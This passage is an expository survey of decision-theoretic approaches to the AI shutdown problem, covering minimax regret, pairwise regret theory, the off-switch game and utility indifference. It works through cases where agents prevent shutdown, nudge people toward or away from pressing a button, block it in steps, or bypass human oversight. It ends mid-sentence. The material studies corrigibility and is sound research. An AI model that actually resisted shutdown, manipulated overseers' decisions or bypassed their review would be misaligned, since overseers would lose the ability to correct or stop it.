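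The agent's beliefs can be represented by a set of priors, each giving a different probability q that running is good. The agent can then choose the option whose highest expected regret across these priors is lowest. Halpern and Leung describe this rule, which is usually called minimax expected regret. Hayashi (2008) derived it from axioms in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, as a generalisation of Savage's rule. Suppose first that the set contains every possible prior, so that the rule is ordinary minimax regret across the two hypotheses.

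Let shutdown be worth 0 under both hypotheses. An option that leads to a press with probability p is then worth a(1 − p) if running is good and −b(1 − p) if running is bad. Prevent is the best option in the first case and Cause in the second, so the option's regret is a(p − f) if running is good and b(h − p) if it is bad. The table gives the larger of these two regrets when f is 0, g is 0.2 and h is 1.

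| | Chance of a press | a = 10, b = 10 | a = 10, b = 8 | a = 10, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Leave | 0.2 | 8 | 6.4 | 2 |
| Cause | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With equal stakes, the agent leaves the button alone. Interfering itself loses the agent no utility here, as in Thornley's setting. When the agent was sure that running was good, this meant that Leave could at best tie with Prevent, but now the agent strictly prefers Leave.

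The result depends on the stakes. If running can do only 1 unit of harm, the agent chooses Prevent, because Leave puts 2 units of benefit at risk. When a is 10 and g is 0.2, it chooses Prevent if b is below 2, Leave if b is between 2 and 12.5, and Cause if b is above 12.5. An expected-utility agent with a single q never strictly prefers Leave. It chooses Prevent if qa is greater than (1 − q)b, Cause if qa is smaller, and is indifferent between all three if the two are equal.

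### Hedging and Better Chances

In the middle case, where a is 10 and b is 8, the agent violates Thornley's Better Chances condition. Since f is 0 and h is 1, the agent is certain to keep running if it chooses Prevent and certain to shut down if it chooses Cause. It prefers running to shutdown, because the largest regret is 8 for running and 10 for shutdown. Under Better Chances, it must then prefer a higher chance of running to a lower one, and so prefer Prevent to Leave. But it prefers Leave, whose largest regret is 6.4.

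Thornley's case for Better Chances is hard to dispute when the agent knows what the two prizes are worth. The seed-bank agent doesn't know this, so it hedges by splitting the chances between running and shutdown, which limits how badly it can do under either hypothesis. Under Halpern and Leung's Ambiguity Aversion axiom, if an agent is indifferent between two options, a random mixture of them is at least as good as either. Their delivery robot has a largest regret of 10,000 whether it carries on with its possibly broken cupcakes or goes back for new ones, but only 5,000 if it does each with probability one half.

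The agent's choice also depends on which options are on the menu. If Cause is removed in the middle case, Leave becomes the best option if running is bad, so Prevent's largest regret falls from 8 to 1.6. Leave's largest regret is now 2, so the agent chooses Prevent. Offered any two of the three options, the agent chooses the one with the lower chance of a press, as Better Chances requires. It chooses Leave over Prevent only when Cause is also available. Cause therefore acts as a decoy, which violates Option Set Independence.

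But an agent can hedge in this way without being menu-dependent. Suppose running is worth 10 and shutdown 0 under one hypothesis, and these values are reversed under the other. A maximin agent compares each option's expected value under the hypothesis less favourable to that option. This is 0 for Prevent, 2 for Leave and 0 for Cause, so the agent leaves the button alone, and it would do so even if Cause were not available. As Halpern and Leung note, adding options never changes how maximin ranks the others. Both agents leave the button alone because they hedge, and menu dependence only affects when the regret agent hedges.

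Maximin has its own weakness, because it compares levels of value across hypotheses. If shutdown is worth 0 under both hypotheses and running is worth 10 under one and −10 under the other, the worst cases are −10 for Prevent, −8 for Leave and 0 for Cause, so a maximin agent shuts itself down. Minimax regret gives the same answer on either scale, because it uses only differences in value within each hypothesis.

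Under both rules, the agent also needs a definite probability that people will press the button. Suppose it instead treats what people would do if left alone as another unknown, as it did when it had no view about how likely a press was. Leave then has a regret of a if running is good and people press, and of b if running is bad and they do not. If a is 10 and b is 8, Leave's largest regret is 10, and the agent chooses Prevent again. So the hedge works only for an agent that has a definite probability that people will press the button but no definite probability that running is good. That combination is odd, because much of the evidence about one would also be evidence about the other.

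### The press probability that the agent aims for

Suppose the agent also has a fourth option, Nudge, which sets the chance of a press at 0.5, perhaps by dropping hints that something may be wrong with the freezers. With a and b both at 10, Nudge has a regret of 5 under each hypothesis, while Leave has a maximum regret of 8. The agent therefore nudges, raising the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.5, because Nudge is a better hedge. Nudge is not a decoy, since it is never the best option under either hypothesis and so does not change the regrets of the other options.

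The general formula is short. As p rises, the regret if running is good, a(p − f), grows, and the regret if running is bad, b(h − p), shrinks. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

a(p − f) = b(h − p), so p = (fa + hb)/(a + b).

This is the agent's target probability. With f at 0 and h at 1, it is b/(a + b). If a is 10, the target is 0.5 when b is 10, about 0.44 when b is 8, and about 0.09 when b is 1. An agent that could set any probability between f and h would leave the button alone only if people already pressed it with the target probability. For example, if a is 10 and g is 0.2, the agent would leave the button alone only if b were exactly 2.5.

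The agent chose Leave from the original menu because the alternatives were crude. A capable agent has finer ones, such as making a slightly better or worse case for carrying on. It may not need Nudge, because tossing a fair coin between Prevent and Cause also gives a 0.5 chance of a press. (Halpern and Leung do not assume that agents can randomise, but most software can.) Penalising fine adjustments would help a little. If Nudge carried the same penalty under both hypotheses and the other options carried none, the agent would still choose Nudge over Leave for any penalty below 3.

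The target is the same for many narrower sets of priors. For a given q, an option's expected regret is qa(p − f) + (1 − q)b(h − p), which rises with p if q is above b/(a + b) and falls if q is below it. When the set has priors on both sides of this break-even point, the same p as before minimises the highest expected regret. When every prior is above it, the agent wants p as low as possible. With equal stakes, an agent whose priors run from 0.4 to 0.9 still prefers Leave to Prevent, because the highest expected regret is 5.6 for Leave and 6 for Prevent. If evidence lifts the lower limit past 0.5, the agent switches to Prevent. The agent therefore stops hedging once all its priors favour running, even if they are wrong, which is when people most need the button.

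Hayashi also characterises a smooth form of regret aversion. For example, suppose an agent has a single prior and squares its regrets before averaging them, so that large regrets count for more. With stakes of 10 and 10 and even odds, the average squared regret is 50 for Prevent, 34 for Leave and 50 for Cause. This agent leaves the button alone when its probability that running is good is between 0.4 and 0.9. If it can choose any p between 0 and 1, its target chance of a press is its probability that running is bad.

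### The off-switch game

In the seed bank, people press the button with probability 0.2 whether running is good or bad, so the agent can't learn which it is from a press. If people press mainly when running is bad, the agent has a better reason to leave the decision to them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what it is. It can act at once and bypass oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, and switching off is worth 0.

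Their main theorem is that a robot that maximises expected utility never does worse by waiting, provided the human is rational. A rational human allows the action when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. The average of these values is at least as high as the average from acting or from switching off, and strictly higher than both if the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

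*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking outright has an expected value of 10. Asking first has an expected value of 18, because Alice approves with probability 0.6 and the booking is then worth 30 on average.

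The First Theorem assumes that Prevent, Leave and Cause do not affect what the agent can expect once the button's status is settled, but in the off-switch game they do. A robot that carries on because a well-informed human approved can expect a good result, whereas bypassing the human teaches it nothing. The two theorems therefore do not conflict.

The incentive to wait depends on the human's competence. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They show that a robot that is certain of U has reason to wait only if the human is rational. If a robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the incentive grows with the variance of that belief and with how closely the human's decisions track U. It shrinks as the human becomes more likely to overrule the robot's best guess,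 especially when the robot expects a lot to be at stake. They point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

### A human who makes mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* ends by suggesting research on robots whose policies are robust to a class of human policies. Minimax regret is a natural way to choose such a policy. Suppose the action either gains a or loses b, the robot has no prior over the two, and the human makes the wrong decision with probability e.

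| | Regret if the action is good | Regret if the action is bad | Largest regret, stakes 10 and 10 | Largest regret, stakes 10 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | b | 10 | 1 |
| Switch off | a | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Defer | ea | eb | 10e | 10e |

With equal stakes, the robot defers to anyone who is not certain to be wrong. It defers even to a human who gets four decisions in five wrong (e = 0.8), because its largest regret from deferring is 8, compared with 10 from acting or switching off. If the robot can also toss a fair coin between acting and switching off, its largest regret from doing so is only 5, so it tosses the coin instead of deferring to this human. With the coin available, it defers only if e is below 0.5.

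With stakes of 10 and 1, acting has a largest regret of 1, so the robot defers only if e is below 0.1. Randomising can weaken its deference further. At e = 0.05, deferring has a largest regret of 0.5, but the robot can lower this to about 0.34 by deferring about 69% of the time and acting without asking otherwise.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) calculates what an expected-utility robot does with a human who errs in this way. The value of deferring is the gain from good actions that the human allows, minus the loss from bad actions that the human allows. A robot that thinks the two hypotheses equally likely therefore defers when e is below 0.5 with stakes of 10 and 10, and when e is below about 0.09 with stakes of 10 and 1. The regret minimiser is much more deferential than this when the stakes are equal and it has no coin, but with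 a coin it has the same threshold.

The regret minimiser still needs some idea of how often the human errs. Without one, it has to give full weight to the possibility that the human will get this decision wrong. With stakes of 10 and 8, deferring then has a largest regret of 10 and acting has a largest regret of 8, so it acts without asking, even if the human is in fact reliable.

A robot can also have reason to bypass a rational human if each knows something the other does not. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and gives an example in which an agent helps someone delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Both versions are equally likely, as are both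 kinds of code. On version 1.0, legacy code works and is worth 3, but modern code crashes the computer, for a loss of 5. If the agent asks about all its code, a user with version 1.0 does best to say no every time, because saying yes gives −1 on average. The user then loses the benefit of the legacy code. The agent can do better by not asking in some cases, even though both want the same thing and the user makes no mistakes.

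### Agents that would rather not ask

Neth argues that even agents that are uncertain about human preferences may not defer, for two reasons. The first is that they may not value information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's 1967 result that an agent never expects free information to make its choices worse. Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule.

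Neth doubts both assumptions. Developers may want agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, or that use sets of probabilities when they have too little evidence for a single one. Agents of either kind sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Perfect conditionalization is also computationally intractable, and an agent that assigns any probability to updating wrongly will sometimes have reason to refuse information.

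This affects minimax expected regret directly. Suppose an agent thinks an action is good with probability exactly 0.6, and acting gains 10 if it is good and loses 10 if it is bad, so acting has an expected value of 2. Someone offers a free opinion, but the agent knows only that this person is right somewhere between 20% and 90% of the time. If the agent updates separately for each possible level of reliability, the probability that the action is good ranges from about 0.27 to 0.93 after a favourable opinion and from about 0.14 to 0.86 after an unfavourable one. Both ranges include the break-even point of 0.5, so the agent would toss a fair coin whatever it heard. By its present beliefs, tossing the coin has an expected value of only 1, so it expects advice to make its choice worse and acts without asking.

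Neth's second reason applies even to agents that meet all of Good's assumptions. Suppose Rob now thinks that the hotel's value to Alice is anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself, Rob does better by booking without asking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because a robot that defers also gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. If the chance of a misleading answer were 2%, Rob would still be willing to listen to Alice, but he would book whatever she said.

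Minimax regret does better in this example. For an agent with no prior over the hotel's value, the largest possible regret is 10 from booking outright and 90 times the chance of a misleading answer from asking, so the agent asks as long as that chance is below about 11%. It is more patient than Rob because it gives full weight to the possibility that Alice would hate the hotel, while Rob gives that possibility a probability of only 0.1.

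Neth considers the reply that a robot should not defer to someone who may be wrong, which is reasonable if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare developers from specifying human preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth sees a general dilemma for attempts to prove that AI systems will defer. A guarantee that rests on strong assumptions about how an agent decides and learns may not cover real agents, but little can be proved from weaker assumptions. Minimax regret does not require a prior over the hotel's value, but it does require the stakes and an error rate, and the results above change with both.

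### Options that people cannot compare

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns about the human's utility from the human's past choices. The earlier results still hold. A robot that is uncertain about the utility always does best to defer to a rational human, and one that is certain never does best to defer to an error-prone human. If asking lowers the payoff at all, a robot that is certain bypasses even a rational human. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used a single best estimate of the utility never deferred.

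A further extension allows the human to find options incomparable. In one version, the human cannot tell two options apart if their utilities are close. In another, the human has several utilities that can conflict, and the robot compares its actions by dominance, so one action beats another only if it is better on every utility. With several utilities and a rational human, no alternative dominates deferring when the robot is uncertain. This result is weaker than the original theorem because deferring may not dominate the alternatives either, which leaves the robot undecided.

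In the seed bank, you can treat the two hypotheses as two utilities. With stakes of 10 and 10, Prevent is worth 10 on the first and −10 on the second, Leave is worth 8 and −8, and Cause is worth 0 on both. None dominates another, so a dominance rule permits all three. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a rule that permits an option only if it is best on at least one utility. That rule permits Prevent and Cause but excludes Leave, which is never best. Under this second rule the agent always interferes with the button, so incomparability alone is not enough to protect it.

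A longer version, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), argues that robots should learn from people who are free to say that they cannot choose. Developers often train language models on human choices between pairs of answers, and usually make people pick one. Someone who finds two answers incomparable may pick differently on different days. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat the inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer.

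Benavoli and colleagues also propose a solution to the shutdown problem. When they simply add the value of following a shutdown instruction to the value of the task, they get the same kind of impossibility as Thornley. They therefore make the preference about shutdown depend on what the human has said and give it absolute priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for evading an instruction to shut down. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Absolute priority answers Thornley's worry that a trained dislike of interference might be too weak, but not the worry that the agent might learn too narrow an idea of what counts as interference. Benavoli and colleagues say that a preference that depends on the instruction is hard to learn from data about people's choices.

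## Pairwise regret theory and cyclic preferences

Minimax regret compares an option with the best result on the menu in each state. Economists usually use "regret theory" to mean a different idea, which David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 to describe how people choose under risk. Their agent has ordinary probabilities and compares options two at a time. Its preferences can be cyclic, so it can violate Transitivity, another condition of the First Theorem. The button examples here are invented, with figures calculated from the theory's formula.

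### Comparing options state by state

Let X give x(s) in state s, let Y give y(s), and let p(s) be the probability of s. As Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, set out the theory, the agent prefers X to Y when

Σ p(s) ψ(x(s), y(s)) > 0.

The function ψ(x, y) measures elation or regret at getting x when the other option would have given y. It rises with x, falls with y, and changes sign when x and y swap places. If ψ(x, y) is u(x) − u(y), the agent maximises expected utility. Regret theorists usually also assume that for x > y > z, ψ(x, z) is greater than ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z), so one large difference outweighs two smaller ones that add up to it.

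A simple function of this kind multiplies each difference by its own size, so that 2 counts as 4 and −2 as −4. This function can reproduce a well-known pattern of choices that expected utility cannot. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, even though the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that Bell's version of regret also allows both choices if the gambles are independent.

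The same function produces a cycle with three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A is 1 better than B in two states and 2 worse in the third. The weighted differences are 1, 1 and −4, so the agent prefers B. By the same arithmetic it prefers C to B, and A to C. An agent that averaged the payoffs would be indifferent, since each option averages 2.

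Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer found cyclic preferences in people too. Many of their subjects chose a 30% chance of winning 18 over a certain 4, the certain 4 over a 60% chance of winning 8, and the 60% chance of 8 over the 30% chance of 18. Bikhchandani and Segal suspect that people make such choices when they give little thought to small sums, and that cycles are less likely when the stakes are high.

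### The button, two options at a time

Suppose again that running is worth 10 and shutdown 0, and that interfering is free. Prevent and Leave give different results only if people would press the button under one and not the other. The chance of a press only under Leave, minus the chance of one only under Prevent, is g − f, however presses under the two options are correlated. The comparison is therefore (g − f)ψ(10, 0), which is positive, so the agent chooses Prevent. Likewise, it prefers Leave to Cause and Prevent to Cause. With only two possible results, the preferences cannot form a cycle under any regret function.

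Thornley found it hard to see how violating Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable. Under pairwise regret theory, an agent can have cyclic preferences over other options and still interfere with the shutdown button exactly as the First Theorem predicts.

When interfering lowers the agent's payoff by c, regret changes how much payoff the agent will give up to interfere. Let f be 0. Prevent gives 10 − c for certain, so it is 10 − c better than Leave if people would press and c worse if they would not. An agent that squares these differences chooses Prevent when g(10 − c)² is greater than (1 − g)c². The table shows the value of c below which each agent chooses Prevent.

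| Chance of a press under Leave | Expected utility | Pairwise regret | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.87 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.67 | 5 |

The regret agent acts as if the chance of a press were closer to one half than it is. When g is 0.2, it behaves like an expected-utility agent that puts the chance at one third. Raising the differences to a higher power brings its limit closer to minimax regret's limit of 5. Since people will rarely use most off-switches, this kind of regret generally makes an agent more willing to interfere.

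### Blocking the button in steps

The agent's preferences can form cycles once it has options that only partly reduce the chance of shutdown. Suppose it can give up 2 units to cut the chance that people press the shutdown button from 0.2 to 0.1, or 4 units to cut it to 0. It loses those units even if people then shut it down.

| | A half-measure would stop the press (0.1) | Only a full block would stop it (0.1) | People will not press (0.8) |
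|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Half-measure | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| Full block | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The half-measure is 8 better than Leave in one state and 2 worse in the others. Squaring these differences and weighting them by probability gives 6.4 against 3.6, so the agent prefers the half-measure. The full block is also 8 better than the half-measure in one state, though a different one, and 2 worse in the others, so the agent prefers the full block. But the full block is 6 better than Leave with probability 0.2 and 4 worse with probability 0.8, which gives 7.2 against 12.8, so the agent prefers Leave to the full block.

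An agent with these preferences would refuse to block its button in one step but could end up blocking it in two. An expected-utility agent would refuse each step, because reducing the chance of a press by 0.1 is worth only 1 to it. Dividing the protection into smaller steps makes the problem worse. With ten steps of 0.02 each, the regret agent would give up almost 1.25 for every step, or almost 12.5 in all, which is more than the 10 that running is worth.

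### Transitive regret is expected utility

Perhaps a developer could keep regret and remove the cycles. Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, proved that this leaves only expected utility. More exactly, if a preference comes from pairwise regret and is complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (better results in every state make an option better), it is an expected-utility preference. The argument is short when the agent averages ψ:

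1. Take three equally likely states and any payoffs x, y and z. Compare the options (x, y, z), (z, x, y) and (y, z, x).
2. Comparing each option with the next, and the last with the first, always gives the same three terms: ψ(x, z), ψ(y, x) and ψ(z, y). If their sum is not zero, the preferences form a cycle. A transitive agent must therefore be indifferent, with a sum of zero.
3. Since ψ changes sign when its arguments change places, ψ(x, z) = ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) for all x, y and z.
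4. Fix some payoff r and define u(x) as ψ(x, r). Then ψ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y), and the average of ψ is a difference in expected utility.

Their theorem also covers agents that combine regret in some way other than averaging. In *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, Chang and Liu (2024) found that an early step in the proof fails without Completeness. In one of their counterexamples, the agent never weakly prefers anything to anything. Bikhchandani and Segal restored the missing assumptions in their *Errata*, and in *Continuity and Monotonicity of Preferences and Probabilistic Equivalence* (2024) they proved the step under a weaker form of continuity. Neither agent in the counterexamples prefers more to less, so the counterexamples do not offer a design for a useful agent.

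They do show how much depends on Completeness, which Thornley would rather give up. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contrasts regret theories, which drop Transitivity and keep Completeness, with multi-utility theories, which drop Completeness and keep Transitivity. Its experimental data show people violating both at once, and theorists have yet to put a model of such preferences into the standard form for choice under risk.

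Chang and Liu questioned a step about options that give the same results with the same probabilities. A transitive regret agent is indifferent between such options, but an intransitive one may not be. In the worked cycle, A, B and C each give 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Thornley's framework would treat them as a single lottery, so if an agent prefers one to another, its preferences are not over lotteries.

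This opens a small gap in the First Theorem. Let f be 0, and suppose the agent's work would have A's results after Prevent but B's results after Leave, unless people press the button, which makes the result 0. While the agent runs, each result has the same probability after Prevent as after Leave, but occurs in different states. The comparison of Prevent with Leave equals (16g − 2)/3, so the agent prefers Leave when g is below 1/8. But people's control of the button is not the reason for this preference. If the work had C's results after Leave, the agent would choose Prevent for every g. And if the work's results after Leave were independent of its results after Prevent, the differences would cancel and only the chance of a press would matter.

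Regret theory allows several families of transitive preferences beyond expected utility if the agent compares each result with the whole distribution of results from the other option. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) motivates this comparison with a gambler who loses at roulette, who is unlikely to compare the loss with a particular roll of the dice at a craps table. All of these preferences favour moving probability from a worse result to a better one, so an agent that prefers running to shutdown still chooses Prevent when doing so sacrifices nothing else.

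### Larger menus

A theory of pairwise choice does not determine what an agent with cyclic preferences over three options should choose when all three are available. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, extended regret theory to such cases. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, gave axioms under which a preference between two options depends on what else is available. Handling larger menus this way means giving up Option Set Independence.

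An agent that averages each option's squared regret, measured against the best result in each state, illustrates the exchange. With two options on the menu, it chooses exactly as the pairwise formula does, because only the worse option in each state has any regret. With all three on the menu, the average squared regret is 10 for Leave, 9.6 for the half-measure and 13.2 for the full block. This gives a complete and transitive ranking with the half-measure on top. If Leave is removed, the agent switches to the full block, so Leave was acting as a decoy.

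Other decoys can stop this agent from interfering with the button, even though it has a single prior. When g is 0.2 and Prevent lowers the payoff by 3, Prevent has an average squared regret of 7.2 and Leave has one of 9.8, so the agent interferes. Adding a project worth 12 if people do not press and −20 if they do raises these averages to 20 for Prevent and 13 for Leave. The agent then leaves the button alone, and it does not take up the project because the project's average is 145.8.

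A decoy can also make the agent switch from Leave to Prevent. When Prevent lowers the payoff by 4, the agent chooses Leave, but adding an escape worth 10 if people press the button and −20 if they do not makes it choose Prevent, even though it doesn't use the escape. When interfering is free and certain to work, no decoy can produce even the tie that minimax regret allowed, because the average includes the regret in every state, not only the largest regret.

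Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, showed that a simple requirement against manipulation determines the form of regret theory for larger menus. Squared regret, like minimax regret, gives some protection against manipulation, since adding an option can change the choice among the others only if the new option would be best in some state.

### Money pumps

The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that someone can exploit them. Steven Humphrey, an experimental economist, calls this a common but controversial justification for Transitivity. Suppose the agent in the worked cycle holds A. A dealer offers to exchange A for B, then B for C, then C for A, each time for a fee of 0.2. The agent would pay up to about 0.24 for each exchange, so it accepts all three. It ends up with A again, having lost 0.6, and the dealer can repeat the offers.

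The button creates the same opportunity. After the agent has paid 2 for the half-measure and 2 more for the full block, someone can offer to restore the button and refund the agent 3.5. The agent accepts, because it prefers Leave to the full block even after losing 0.5. It is now back where it started and would buy the half-measure again.

The main worry for safety is that the agent may stop at the full block, rather than that a dealer could profit from it. Blocking the button usually uses time, effort or computing power that the agent can't get back, so the last exchange is usually unavailable and the sequence ends there. People could in principle use the cycle to lead the agent back to Leave, but anyone else who controlled its options could lead it away again.

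A developer also couldn't easily confine the cycles to unimportant choices. Bikhchandani and Segal prove that if an agent averages ψ and has even one cycle, it has cycles arbitrarily close to every option and cycles among options arbitrarily far apart. They construct a cycle near any given option by adding a small chance of a gamble like A, B or C to that option. If the agent combines its regrets in some other way, it can have cycles among nearby options and none among distant ones, or the reverse.

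Loomes and Sugden replied that under their extended theory, an agent with cyclic pairwise preferences would not cycle through its options forever or lose all its money. An agent can stop a cycle by choosing once from the whole menu, but with the three button options, this led it to choose the half-measure.

Foresight can also stop the pump. If the agent sees that buying the half-measure will lead it to buy the full block, it is in effect choosing between Leave and the full block. It prefers Leave, so it refuses the first offer. But this depends on which offers come later. Suppose the agent also expects to be offered the refund of 3.5 if it buys the full block. It knows that it would accept and end up with Leave at a loss of 0.5. It prefers keeping the half-measure to that outcome, so it would refuse the full block. It can therefore safely buy the half-measure, which it prefers to Leave. So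 a far-sighted agent leaves the button alone if the full block is the last offer, but interferes if it expects a later chance to undo the interference.

Koch and colleagues answer critics who say that utilities are incoherent if they depend on what would have happened under another choice. They prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms, including Transitivity, if the description of each result includes what the alternatives would have given. Getting B instead of A then counts as a different result from getting B instead of C. They agree that preferences can still be cyclic if you describe options only by their actual results. The fuller description may clear the agent of incoherence, but it does not change what the agent does when someone offers it the half-measure and then the full block.

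The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine someone choosing between two games of Russian roulette, with chances of death of 1/6 and 1/7. A utility function gives a game one point if the player survives it but would have died in the other, except that the safer game gets only half a point. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected scores are 5/42 for the more dangerous game and 3/42 for the safer one, so the player chooses the more dangerous one. Gelman and Mikhaeil think this absurd. Koch and colleagues reply that the same utilities could be reasonable for a judge who thinks it worse to cause a crime by imposing bail than to fail to prevent one.

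The supposedly absurd choice is the desirable one for a shutdown button. If death is replaced with shutdown, the more dangerous game with Leave and the safer one with Prevent, the agent leaves the button alone. However, this result depends on the outcomes of the two options being independent. If every press that still happens under Prevent would also have happened under Leave, Leave never keeps the agent running when Prevent would not. Leave then scores 0 and Prevent scores 1/84, so the agent chooses Prevent. To stop this, developers would have to give the agent no credit for staying on by interfering, or penalize it for doing so. The agent would then care whether it had interfered, which violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation and brings back Thornley's doubts about whether developers could reliably train such an aversion.

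## Paying the agent for being shut down

The regret rules change how the agent compares its options, but not the value of shutdown. Utility indifference instead changes the value of shutdown. The agent still maximises expected utility, but when people press the button it receives credit for what it could have achieved by carrying on, so it loses nothing from the press. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010, and Thornley names Armstrong's 2015 version as a way to violate Option Set Independence.

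Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong, analysed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent with no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, rather than one that has a reason but is penalised for acting on it. They argue that an agent penalised for deception will look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compare penalising deception to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

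### How much to pay

In their model the agent acts, people either press the button or do not, and the agent acts again. Let v be the value of the agent's work after a given first action if nobody presses the button, p the chance of a press, and r the reward for shutting down after one. The action is then worth

(1 − p)v + pr.

Two theorems show that the reward r can be too low or too high. Suppose an action lowers v. If it also makes a press less likely, the agent will prefer it to its default action when r is low enough. If it makes a press more likely, the agent will prefer it to the default when r is high enough. An agent whose reward is too high might do harm on purpose so that people shut it down.

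The figures in this table are illustrative calculations from the model.

| | Chance of a press | Value of work without a press | Worth if r = 5 | Worth if r = 10 | Worth if r = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Leave | 0.4 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Cause | 0.8 | 9 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 11.4 |

Prevent beats Leave when r is below 7, and Cause beats Leave when r is above 10.5. The lower limit is 9 − (1 × 0.6 / 0.3), where 1 is the cost of Prevent, 0.6 is the chance that nobody presses under Leave, and 0.3 is the amount by which Prevent raises that chance. The upper limit is 9 plus the corresponding quantity for Cause.

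Soares and colleagues set r equal to the highest value that the agent could obtain without a press. Here that value is 10, which lies between the limits. The less the agent loses by interfering, the more exact the reward has to be. If Prevent and Cause each lowered the value of the work by only 0.1, r would have to lie between 9.7 and 10.05.

A simulation in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows how precisely the agent's reward may have to be set. An agent runs a car factory and prefers making petrol cars to electric ones until people press a button that makes petrol cars count against it. It can use a tenth of its capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for each electric car made after the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, at 2 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

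### A payment that follows the menu

Suppose the agent's prospects improve, so that its work is worth 20 after Leave and 19 after Prevent or Cause. The limits on r move to 17 and 20.5. If r stays fixed at 10, Prevent is worth 18.1 and Leave only 16, so the agent chooses Prevent. If r instead rises to 20 to match the best value on the menu, Leave is worth 20, Cause 19.8 and Prevent 19.1, so the agent chooses Leave. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown, wins the lottery, and then has a reason to prevent it.

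A payment that changes with the available options in this way violates Option Set Independence. When the best way of carrying on is worth 10, the agent is indifferent between that and being shut down. If a way of carrying on worth 20 becomes available, the payment rises and the agent prefers shutdown to the option worth 10, although nothing else about those two options has changed.

The moving payment lets the agent avoid the Second Theorem. Under a fixed ranking, each of the fact-finding agent's short trajectories could tie with at most one long trajectory. With the moving payment, shutdown ties on every menu with the best available long trajectory, which the agent would choose if it stayed on. The agent therefore lacks the preference about the press that the First Theorem relies on. Its patience does not matter, because the payment includes whatever it hoped to gain later. Even a small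 loss from interfering is then enough to protect the button, which the Third Theorem ruled out for patient agents with menu-independent preferences.

Of the rules considered so far, this is the clearest case of menu dependence protecting the button. Minimax regret protected it only when a suitable decoy was available, whereas decoys have little effect here. The payment equals the highest v on the menu, and an action's worth is an average of its own v and the payment. No action can therefore be worth more than the payment, and the action with the highest v is always worth exactly that much. A new option either leaves the payment unchanged or becomes a best choice itself.

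But the agent has a reason to choose Leave only if interfering lowers the value of its work. In Thornley's shutdown-influencing state, interfering doesn't lower that value, so all three actions have the same value. Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the choice of an exactly indifferent agent is often undefined. If developers told the agent to do what people say whenever it is indifferent, it would defer to them whenever it could affect the chance of shutdown, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

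A single payment for the whole menu has another flaw. If r is 10, an action that is certain to bring about a press is worth 10 however much of the agent's work it destroys. Soares and colleagues therefore also define a payment that depends on the action taken:

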